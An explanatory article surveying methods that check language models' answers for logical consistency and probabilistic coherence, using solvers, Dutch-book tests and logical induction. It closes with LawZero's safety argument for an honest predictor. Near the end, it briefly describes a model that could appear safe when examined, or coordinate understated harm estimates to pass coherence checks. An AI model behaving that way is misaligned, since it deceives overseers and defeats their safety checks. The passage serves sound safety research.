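When a solver finds a contradiction, *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) proposes giving the model a minimal inconsistent set of constraints instead of only a failure message. A program finds this set by trying to remove each constraint in turn, and the extra solver calls take little computation compared with a call to the model. The model can then compare those few constraints with the original text and either correct a faulty translation or conclude that the problem has no solution. According to the paper, a model is likely to abandon that conclusion if it is told only that the solver found no solution.

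This method can expose contradictions that the translation introduced, but not contradictions in the original sentences that the translation lost, because the solver then returns a satisfying assignment and there is no minimal inconsistent set to inspect. A reader can still check the assignment against the original sentences. In the Dr Brown example, the assignment would put him on project A and not on project B, and a reader could see that this breaks the original rule.

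## A language model's answers checked by a solver

Researchers make a language model's knowledge explicit by asking it questions and recording the answers, a process called elicitation. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reports that one question-answering model answered that oxygen is colourless, that the colour of oxygen is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green.

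Since 2021, several research groups have used solvers to find and resolve such conflicts. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model questions and record each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Find the logical links between the answers, such as "if this is true, that must be false".
3. Give each answer and each link a cost, which the solver pays if it overrides the answer or breaks the link.
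4. Let the solver choose the truth values with the lowest total cost.

### The cheapest way out

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, found that the model Macaw answered "yes" when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet. Suppose its confidences were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and that the rule "if a sparrow is a bird and birds have feet, then a sparrow has feet" has a weight of 0.80. The solver has these options:

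| What the solver does | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Keeps all three answers and breaks the rule | 0.80 |
| Accepts that a sparrow has feet | 0.60 |
| Denies that birds have feet | 0.90 |
| Denies that a sparrow is a bird | 0.95 |
| Changes two or more answers | at least 1.50 |

Changing the third answer carries the lowest penalty, and it is also the correct change. But if the rule had a weight of 0.50, the solver would break the rule and leave the contradiction in place. If the rule had a weight of 1 and the model had been 92% confident that sparrows have no feet, the solver would return the answer that birds have no feet. The lowest penalty depends on the model's confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong.

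This is a weighted MaxSAT problem. Every clause has a weight, and the solver looks for an assignment that minimizes the total weight of the false clauses. Here each answer is a clause with one literal, and the rule is a clause with three. The problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a list of clauses is consistent exactly when the minimum total is zero. It can also be hard where satisfiability is easy. A program can test two-literal clauses for consistency in linear time, but deciding whether some assignment keeps the total weight of the false ones below a given limit is NP-complete. An assignment shows that a particular total is achievable, but not that it is the minimum.

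The penalty for overriding an answer affects which answers the solver changes. BeliefBank uses the model's confidence multiplied by a constant, so the penalty for overriding an answer at 0.99 is only a tenth larger than for one at 0.90. ConCoRD, the system by Mitchell and colleagues, uses the logarithm of the odds, which makes the first penalty about twice the second.

### Where the links come from

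For BeliefBank, people supplied the links. Kassner and colleagues asked Macaw about 85 animals and plants, and selected rules such as "if *X* is a dog, *X* has a tail" from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They also assumed that neighbouring classes in a hierarchy, such as birds and fish, share no members. This gave 2,612 rules for 12,525 facts.

Macaw answered "yes" far too often. It did so for about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were correct. It also answered "yes" to "a poodle is a bathroom", for example. The solver corrected many of these errors. Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Changing the plant answer to "no" would have broken several other rules, including the rule that a tree is a plant, so the solver changed the vertebrate answer instead.

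The solver also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked these traits to being a cat, and together these rules outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a feline.

The gain in accuracy counts for less because the test was easier than one with independent labels. People labelled only some of the 12,525 facts by hand, and the researchers derived the other labels by applying the rules. The solver enforced the same rules, which pushed the model's answers towards the answer key, although the solver still had to pick the right answer to change.

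ConCoRD uses a second model, trained for natural language inference, to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, so it doesn't need hand-written rules. If the first model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan, the second model can mark the two answers as incompatible, and the solver can change the Afghan one to Kabul, the first model's second most likely answer. On the BeliefBank questions, these estimated links led to more accurate answers than the hand-collected ones did, so the gain in accuracy cannot all come from enforcing the rules behind the answer key. For the larger of two Macaw models, 723 of the solver's changes improved the answers and 277 made them worse.

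ConCoRD compares statements in pairs, but the solver processes all the links at once, so it can detect a contradiction that runs through a long chain of them. Pairwise links cannot represent a rule that needs two premises together, like the one about sparrows, unless one premise is left implicit.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, a system that gets its rules from the language model itself. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, the model generates statements that would together imply it. REFLEX checks whether the model accepts those statements and the implication, then has the model generate support for each statement in the same way, up to five levels deep. It also adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. In one example, the model rejected the statement "heating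 ice will leave a puddle" but accepted two other statements and that they implied it. The solver reversed the rejection, which gave the right answer.

The table gives the results, as percentages, for BeliefBank with the solver alone, ConCoRD with the larger Macaw model, and REFLEX on one of its three sets of questions.

| System | Source of the links | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People, using databases | 72.5 → 96.0 | 69.3 → 85.8 (F1) |
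| ConCoRD | A second model | 87.1 → 94.7 | 85.5 → 93.1 (F1) |
| REFLEX | The same model | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 (share correct) |

The rows are not directly comparable. Even the two that share the BeliefBank questions use different rules, and the smaller Macaw model scored 69.3 in one article and 83.1 in the other before any correction. REFLEX made answers 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent on all three of its question sets, while accuracy hardly changed.

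"Consistency" in the table is the share of rules with a true conclusion, counting only rules whose condition the system accepts. A score of 96% means that 4% of these rules are still broken, so the answers and rules cannot all be true together. That may be acceptable, since many everyday rules have exceptions. REFLEX also discards the rules that remain broken, so the answers and rules it keeps are consistent, but it loses some implications that the model had accepted.

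### Milliseconds for the solver, minutes for the questions

Although weighted MaxSAT is NP-hard, the solver was the fastest part of these systems. Mitchell and colleagues report that solving took less than 20 milliseconds per question on average. Only one batch of questions in each of two experiments was too hard to solve efficiently, and they used a time limit for those. REFLEX's solver took less than a millisecond per question. Building the network of statements took about ten seconds when as many model calls as possible ran in parallel, and several minutes when they ran one at a time.

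A typical REFLEX network has only a few hundred statements, all about a single question, and the system builds a new network for each question. Two networks can therefore each be consistent and still contradict each other. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one network across many questions, which would catch such conflicts but give the solver a much larger problem.

REFLEX's wrong answers usually resulted from what the model had supplied. In a sample of 50, about 30% involved a missing rule, such as the rule that a person with two lungs can survive the loss of one, and about 30% involved a false statement that the solver did not correct. Bad rules, ambiguous statements and questions with several valid answers were each involved in about 10%. In one bad rule, "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" implied "some people don't mind not breathing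 for an hour".

### Consistent answers can be wrong

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested whether a model's answers respect "not", "and" and "or". For example, a consistent model should accept "*p* and *q*" exactly when it accepts both *p* and *q*. Llama2-7B accepted the statement that Brazil has artistic gymnastics and that the sport was in the 2012 Olympics, but rejected the first claim on its own.

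The researchers gave the models relevant facts along with each question, so the test measures how well the models read and combine information as much as what they know. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, raised average accuracy from 0.69 to 0.88 and average consistency from 0.74 to 0.88. Fine-tuning worked better than instructions in the prompt for the three small models in the main experiments. In one test, clearer instructions alone raised the accuracy of the larger Llama2-70B from 0.77 to 0.99.

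Under one of De Morgan's laws, "not (*p* or *q*)" is equivalent to "not *p* and not *q*". Before fine-tuning, Llama2-13B had a perfect consistency score on this law but an accuracy of 0.25. It accepted every statement, so its answers to the two sides always matched.

On simple facts, the consistency score adds little to the accuracy score. Ghosh and colleagues formed the "negation" of a fact by swapping in a wrong name, so the "negation" of "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam" names a different place. The model is consistent on such a pair if it gets both statements right or both wrong. Llama2-7B scored 0.87 for accuracy and 0.76 for consistency on one dataset, which implies that it got both statements right in about 75% of pairs and both wrong in only about 1%.

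The results were different when the researchers wrote real negations of claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Gemma-2B, another small model, scored 0.95 for consistency but only 0.73 for accuracy. By the same arithmetic, it called the true statement false and the false one true in about a quarter of the pairs, and a solver would find nothing to correct in those.

A model can also be trained to follow the rules, as *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) proposes. The general idea is to penalise the model for giving a high probability to answers that break a rule. Suppose it gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a sparrow has feet" a probability of 0.3. If the two are treated as independent, the probability of breaking the rule "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet" is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. Training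 adjusts the model's weights to reduce this figure. The trained model needs no solver when it answers, but its answers are not guaranteed to obey the rule.

### Case files

A user who asks several questions about the same situation needs consistent answers. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) presents a benchmark of 390 case files about matters such as scheduling, access rights and diagnosis. Each case file comes with about five related questions, and the model must classify each queried statement as entailed by the file, contradicted by it, or unknown.

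The system turns every "entailed" or "contradicted" answer into a logical commitment and adds it to the premises of the case. If a solver finds the result inconsistent, it returns a set of conflicting commitments. The model then gets up to two attempts to revise its latest answer or withdraw earlier ones. If both fail, the system changes the latest answer to "unknown".

For example, the model might answer that two meetings can overlap, and later that the room's capacity is never exceeded, even though the two meetings together would exceed it. The system could then change the first answer to "unknown".

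The main measure is the share of bundles whose commitments are consistent with the case file and each other. "Revision cost" is the average number of commitments that have to change to restore consistency. Other measures record how early and how often contradictions appear. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent bundles | Revision cost | Relative time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
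| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

Voting made individual answers more accurate but did little to make them consistent with each other, because each vote covered only one question. With the solver and repair, 94% of bundles were consistent, though 15% of the answers were still wrong. The other four models in the full comparison showed the same pattern.

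An "unknown" answer adds no commitment, so a model could score perfectly on consistency by answering "unknown" to everything. Salla and colleagues report that the share of such answers hardly changed, which suggests that the gain has another source. A more serious problem is that the system optimises the same test that produces its score. If an answer is translated into logic incorrectly, the solver may miss a contradiction, and the bundle will still be scored as consistent. A manual check found 91% to 95% of the translations correct, depending on the subject. The solver also ran out of time on some complex cases, and the system then answered "unknown".

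The article is also inconsistent in places. It gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1's direct answers as 0.80 in one table and 0.68 in another. It says a solver verified all the labels, but elsewhere it reports that a solver checked only 50 of the 390 cases and that the rest relied on agreement between people.

Every case includes its premises in logic, so a solver could also answer the questions without the model, using the same two tests as Amazon's checks. A solver could not do this if the knowledge were in the model.

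### A hundred million statements

BeliefBank's questions covered 85 animals and plants, while the GPTKB project tries to write out a model's factual knowledge on every subject. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a program that asks the model for facts about one person or thing, as triples such as "Vienna – climate – oceanic". The model picks out the names among its answers, and the program then asks about each one. The first run started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush and stopped ten steps away from him. The run took 27 hours, cost $3,500, and collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects from GPT-4o-mini.

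A second run, described in *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), used the larger model GPT-4.1. It produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects for $14,136, or roughly 7,000 triples per dollar. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were correct, 14% were incorrect, and 11% could not be judged, mostly because they made too little sense. In an automatic check of 1,000 triples, 75.5% were correct and 19.5% were incorrect. If these samples are representative, the collection contains 14 to 20 million false triples.

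A statement can be false without contradicting anything. In the first collection, the entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham is mostly accurate but includes an invented spouse, according to *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024). A list of triples with no negations and no rules is always consistent because its statements can all be true at once. SNOMED CT's definitions are consistent for the same reason. To find a contradiction in such a list, a program needs rules such as "a person has only one date of birth".

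Someone has to supply those rules, and the second collection has 381,000 kinds of relation even after similar names were merged. Checking every pair for possible conflicts would take about 73 billion comparisons. The names can also be ambiguous. In the first collection, the entry for Vienna has "capital" as the relation and "Austria" as its value, presumably to express that Vienna is the capital of Austria. If the entry for Austria had "capital" as the relation and "Vienna" as its value, a program that read both entries the same way would conclude that each is the capital of the other.

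The collection can be asymmetric without being contradictory. If Ann's entry lists Ben as her spouse and Ben's entry lists no spouse, a statement is missing, but the entries don't contradict each other. If Ben's entry lists Cara instead, the entries conflict only if a rule limits people to one spouse at a time and both marriages belong to the same period. *Mining the Mind* (2025), a study of the GPT-4.1 collection, lists inconsistency, ambiguity and invented facts among the collection's major problems.

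Some apparent contradictions arise because two people share a name. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) tries to separate such cases while building its collection of 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects, and lets users inspect those decisions. Merging two people by mistake can create a contradiction that was never in the model's answers, and splitting one person in two can hide a real one.

### What the questions leave out

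Even a hundred million statements cover only the questions put to the model. The GPTKB runs stopped after ten steps and left out any subject that no earlier answer had mentioned. BeliefBank had the same gap on a smaller scale. The version that Mitchell and colleagues used has 85 subjects and 601 properties, which allow 51,085 yes-or-no questions, and it covers 12,636 of them. Many of the others would be pointless, but some that look pointless may be worth asking, as "is a poodle a bathroom?" was with Macaw.

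Answers can also change with the wording of a question or with what came before it. Kassner and colleagues found that adding Macaw's own earlier answers to a question often improved the new answer. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the question included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. But when the added answer was a mistake, "a poodle is not a mammal", Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog. When answers vary like this, it is unclear which one belongs on the list of premises. A researcher can ask a question in several ways and link the versions as equivalent, but the number of possible wordings is unlimited.

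The links are also uncertain. REFLEX uses about 80 rules for a question, so even with a low error rate, some are likely to be wrong. The solver finds the assignment with the lowest total penalty under all the rules it receives, including the wrong ones.

All three solver-based systems correct a record of the model's answers but leave the model itself unchanged, so anyone who asks the model the same question directly may still get the old answer.

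### Leaving the contradictions in place

Bradley Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, leave contradictions in a language model's answers. They use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement, and test separately whether the model can verify each basic statement and whether it can refute it. A statement that it can both verify and refute stays in the record as a contradiction, and one that it can neither verify nor refute stays open.

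Paraconsistent reasoning could suit the answers about oxygen. The gas is colourless but the liquid is pale blue, so a model might give grounds both for and against "oxygen is colourless". If a strict rule linked the two answers, a MaxSAT solver would have to reject one of them, while a paraconsistent reasoner can keep both.

Allen and colleagues prove that connecting the model in this way keeps the logic sound and complete, so the reasoner derives only what follows from the model's judgements and can derive all of it. The proof does not cover the judgements themselves, which the researchers tested using statements based on short factual questions. They present the results as evidence that the method is feasible. The tests do not show how well the reasoner would work on a collection the size of GPTKB, where the model would have to judge each statement twice. Someone who needs to know the colour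 of oxygen would still have to find out why the model gave both answers.

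## Probabilities checked by betting tests

The solvers in REFLEX and similar systems use a model's confidence only to decide which answers to overturn. But the confidences can also conflict with each other. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 has made a mistake, whether or not it rains.

Some contradictions disappear when beliefs come in degrees. If the author in the preface paradox gives each of the book's 300 independent claims a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The author should then be about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake. These 301 probabilities are coherent, which means that at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes matches all of them.

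### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting in 1937. In the betting setup, each stated probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that earns the bettor a profit in every possible outcome. De Finetti's theorem is that the probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

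One half of the proof shows that coherent prices rule out a Dutch book. If some distribution agrees with all the prices, every ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution. Any combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, so it cannot make a profit in every outcome. The other half shows that incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book. The coherent lists of probabilities form a convex region, so a flat surface can separate any list outside the region from all the lists inside it. The direction of that surface gives the stakes for the Dutch book.

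Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the theorem to forecasts of stock returns. They divided each stock's daily return by its recent standard deviation and called the result *z*. In one case, a model gave these probabilities for the next day:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---:|
| *z* is at least −1 and below 0 | 0.4000 |
| *z* is at least 0 and below 1 | 0.3833 |
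| *z* is at least −1 and below 1 | 0.8167 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If *z* falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a unit and owes the same amount on the wide range. If *z* falls elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 in every case.

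### The linear program

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it does not. The bettor chooses a stake *b*ᵢ for each event, with a negative stake for selling:

maximise, over all stakes *b*, the minimum over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

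This is a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the size of the table *M*. The maximum also equals the size of the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the largest amount by which any single probability moves. In the example, raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes the probabilities coherent, and no smaller change does.

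### Where the hardness comes from

The table needs a column for every possible outcome. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's return into four ranges, so *h* days have 4ʰ outcomes. Their largest set of questions covers four days, with 248 events and 256 outcomes, which is a small problem for a computer. Repeating their one-day and two-day questions over 20 days would give 4,840 events but about 1.1 trillion outcomes.

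If every question is about a single day, a program can check each day separately with four columns, because coherent probabilities for separate days always fit together. A large number of outcomes therefore doesn't make the check hard by itself. The difficulty arises when questions connect the days.

The general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any probability distribution over truth assignments gives each clause in a list its stated probability. It is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, because clauses that all have probability 1 are coherent exactly when they can all be true together. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete, even for clauses with only two literals. A program can check such clauses in linear time when they have no probabilities attached, so adding degrees of confidence makes the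 check harder.

If probabilities are coherent, a short certificate can prove it. When any distribution agrees with the probabilities of *n* events, one that uses at most *n* + 1 outcomes also agrees, and anyone can check those outcomes and their weights. A Dutch book is also short, since it consists of *n* stakes, but confirming that it wins in every outcome can require another exponential search.

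### Testing a few statements at a time

A betting test that covers only some of the premises can miss an incoherence, as the dinner for Ann, Ben and Cara shows. Under any seating plan, at most two of the host's three premises are true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. If the host gives each premise a probability of 0.7, a bettor can sell a third of a ticket on each, receive 0.7, and pay out at most 0.667. Any two of these probabilities are coherent on their own. With eleven guests and ten tables, a probability of 0.99 for each of the 55 premises is incoherent, but no test on 54 or fewer of them can detect this.

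Conditional probabilities can conflict in the same way. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) gives an example in which *B* has a probability of 0.5, *A* has a probability of 0.5 if *B* is true, and *A* has a probability of 0.1 overall. The first two figures give "*A* and *B*" a probability of 0.25, so the overall probability of *A* must be at least 0.25.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, grades coherence by how many statements a bettor may combine. Tests on two statements cover a claim and its negation, or two wordings of the same claim. Tests on three cover simple inferences and the sum in the stock example. For any fixed number *k*, a program can run all these tests in polynomial time, because the number of groups of *k* statements grows roughly as the *k*th power of the total number of statements. The 248 events in the four-day set form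 about 2.5 million triples. When *k* equals the total number of statements, this is the full test, which is NP-complete. The depth-bounded logics make a similar tradeoff by limiting the number of nested suppositions.

Dragonevskiy infers that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level, but this does not follow from the hardness of the test. A forecaster could keep a list of a thousand fully described possible worlds and answer each question with the share of worlds in which the statement is true. Its answers would be coherent on every set of questions without anyone checking them. They may be inaccurate, since a thousand worlds cannot represent very rare events well. If the worlds must also satisfy complicated constraints, finding even one is a satisfiability problem. The hardness of the test, however, is a problem for someone who receives a list of probabilities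 without knowing how the forecaster produced them, which is the usual situation with a language model.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date, from August to December 2025. For each, they showed a model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the company and asked about the next day. The four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Each question went to a separate session, as if different users had asked. The study covered 15 models and 365,100 elicitations, 345,500 of which used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

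GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of that. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean of 0.199. On an average stock-day, making its answers coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

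The more coherent models also tended to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The rank correlation between incoherence and this error was 0.91, though the errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models were trained on data from after the test dates, which may have affected their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period began.

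Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 joint questions about two stocks to the questions about each stock, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never reduce this profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. A "linked" set includes every part of one event, such as the four ways in which stock A can fall in its lowest range while stock B falls in one of its own. Those four probabilities must add up to the probability that stock A falls in its lowest range. A "dispersed" set has the same number of joint questions but doesn't include every part of any event. The linked sets were more incoherent by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

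### Coffee, optimism and a gut feeling

GPT-OSS-120B also became less coherent when the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Incoherence rose most when the person expressed optimism or mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If such a remark pulls the answers for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, their sum will exceed 1.

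Other changes to the prompt had less predictable effects. Giving the model a count of how many past returns fell in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count them itself made them less coherent, as did naming the company or adding a news headline. Averaging the answers to repeated questions helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. Most of the incoherence therefore did not come from random variation.

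Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the incoherence in the model's probabilities almost to the level of rounding error. This doesn't help when the questions come from different users, and nobody can put every possible question into one prompt. A later query can also introduce an event that connects two answers from earlier sessions.

The betting test can measure incoherence in forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years after the original dates, and found mean profits of 0.007 to 0.008, though nobody can score those forecasts for accuracy yet.

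### Correcting forecasts without knowing the outcome

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested selected relations between forecasts, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. They also found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Their tests can miss a conflict that depends on a relation outside that selection, whereas the linear program uses every relation among a given set of events.

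One of their measures allows for noise by assuming that a forecaster's answer varies around some underlying probability *t*, with a variance proportional to *t*(1 − *t*). The standard deviation is about five times larger at 0.50 than at 0.01. A difference of one percentage point between the answers to two wordings of a question is therefore much stronger evidence of inconsistency near 0.01 than near 0.50, even though the guaranteed profit is the same.

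Paleka and colleagues also showed that correcting incoherent forecasts can reduce their average error across the events, whatever the outcome. In the stock example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 to make them add up reduces their total squared error by about 0.0004, wherever *z* falls. Because this guaranteed improvement is so small, the strong correlation across models probably reflects differences in general forecasting ability more than a direct benefit from making the probabilities add up.

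### Coherent and wrong

Coherent forecasts can be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and are consistent with each other, so no bettor can guarantee a profit by betting against them.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) investigates how far incoherent answers can disprove a claim of calibration when the outcomes are unknown. Incoherence can count against the claim, but coherence cannot confirm it, because coherent answers may be unrelated to the truth. The amount of incoherence is also an unreliable measure of how poor the calibration is. In one example, the answers are on average 3/16 away from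 the nearest coherent set, but the miscalibration that can be proved is only a third of that.

Dragonevskiy encountered a related problem when training models to resist a simulated bettor. The models were small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Before training, a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by comparing answers to differently formatted questions or to a claim and its negation. Training reduced the profit from negations by a factor of about a hundred, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. For instance, answering 0.5 to everything satisfies every test on a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy prevented this by adding a term that rewarded calibration to the training objective.

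The largest model failed in the opposite way. Its incoherence was close to zero, but it was almost completely confident about most items. A bettor can't make a guaranteed profit from a model that gives a claim a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0, even if the claim is false. Dragonevskiy warns that part of the apparent coherence at this size is blanket overconfidence. The preprint has only one author, and its results may not carry over to larger models, but the betting test has this weakness at any model size.

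### Training on authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training can make a model incoherent even when the training succeeds completely. Suppose half the authors in the training data believe a drug works and half believe it doesn't. The believers write 80% of their texts formally, and the sceptics write 80% of theirs informally. A model trained to predict the next word does best by reproducing these patterns. It would give a probability of 0.8 that the drug works when asked in formal language, and 0.2 when asked informally.

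A bettor could buy a ticket at 0.2 and sell one at 0.8, for a profit of 0.6 whether or not the drug works. The preprint reports this figure as the guaranteed profit, but its definition limits the total stake to one unit and the two tickets use two, so the profit should be 0.3. This doesn't affect the argument. More data or a larger model would not remove the inconsistency, because the training rewards matching the authors in each style and never compares answers across styles.

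In this training data, the style of a text really is evidence about its author's opinion, so one could argue that the model is reasoning correctly. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the drug. That reply works if the two questions mean the same thing. Someone has to judge whether they do, and wording sometimes does indicate what a person is asking. The theorem covers only training to predict text, and commercial chatbots are trained further in ways that could narrow or widen the gap.

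### Logical induction

De Finetti's test assumes that the bettor knows which outcomes are possible, which is an unreasonable standard for mathematics. Arithmetic determines whether a distant digit of π is 7, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must give "this digit is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly answer 0.1.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners with limited computing power in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market that sets prices for mathematical statements every day while a theorem prover gradually proves more of them. The bettors are all the trading strategies that a program can carry out in polynomial time. A bettor exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices that none of these bettors can exploit.

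This guarantees that every price converges to a limit and that the limits are coherent. The price of a provable statement approaches 1, and the price of a disprovable statement approaches 0. If a fast program lists one provable statement each day, the market eventually prices each new statement near 1 on the day it appears, even when its proof would take far longer to find.

The guarantee puts little constraint on prices on any particular day. A logical inductor could price both a statement and its negation at 0.6 for the first million days, because the bettors' gains from this would be finite. No program can calculate in general how long to wait for a price to come close to its limit. If one could, it could be used to separate all the provable statements of arithmetic from all the disprovable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

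Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use. Each day, it considers more bettors and searches for prices at which their combined trades could make at most a tiny profit. It tries prices one after another and tests them against every assignment of truth values to the statements the bettors trade. The number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of statements. The algorithm shows that a program can become coherent in the long run without being coherent from the start, but it is not a practical way to test a language model's answers today.

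### What LawZero's safety argument needs

A proposal for safer AI also uses coherent probabilities. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system that predicts events without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of such a predictor. A guardrail would use the predictor to estimate the risk of harm from each answer and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

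The predictor would have to underestimate risks on many related questions to cause serious harm. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "this file contains working malware" and 0.9 to "running the file will cause harm, if it contains working malware". The probability that running the file will cause harm must then be at least 0.81, so an answer of 0.01 would be incoherent with the other two. To understate this risk coherently, the predictor would also have to give false answers to the other questions.

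Training would penalise inconsistencies between the predictor's probabilities. The predictor can support an answer with a chain of intermediate statements, whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. A rationale that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion breaks the rules of probability and increases the training loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution.

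Consistency alone would not be enough, because a predictor that lowered all its estimates of harm in a coordinated way could pass every betting test. The argument therefore requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the correct Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the predictor's starting assumptions and its data. It also requires that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The main theorem then gives this bound:

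probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others, and *C* is the factor by which training can increase that share. As an illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect *R* and *C* to be small, but have not measured them in a trained system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger systems that use the predictor to take actions.

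In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) favour training for consistency but warn that it does not guarantee honesty. A system could be consistent because it always follows a policy of appearing safe when people examine it. LawZero's proposal is meant to remove the incentive for such a policy, so its safety depends on how the predictor is trained as well as on whether the predictor's answers agree.

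A published prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody expects it to, and publishing a probability *q* raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.5*q*. Only a prediction of 0.2 is still right after publication. Bengio and colleagues want the released probability to stay right after publication, at least approximately. Sometimes several values do, or none does, and separate code then has to choose what to release. A betting test on unpublished answers would not detect a probability that publication makes wrong.

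### Can anyone verify the answers?

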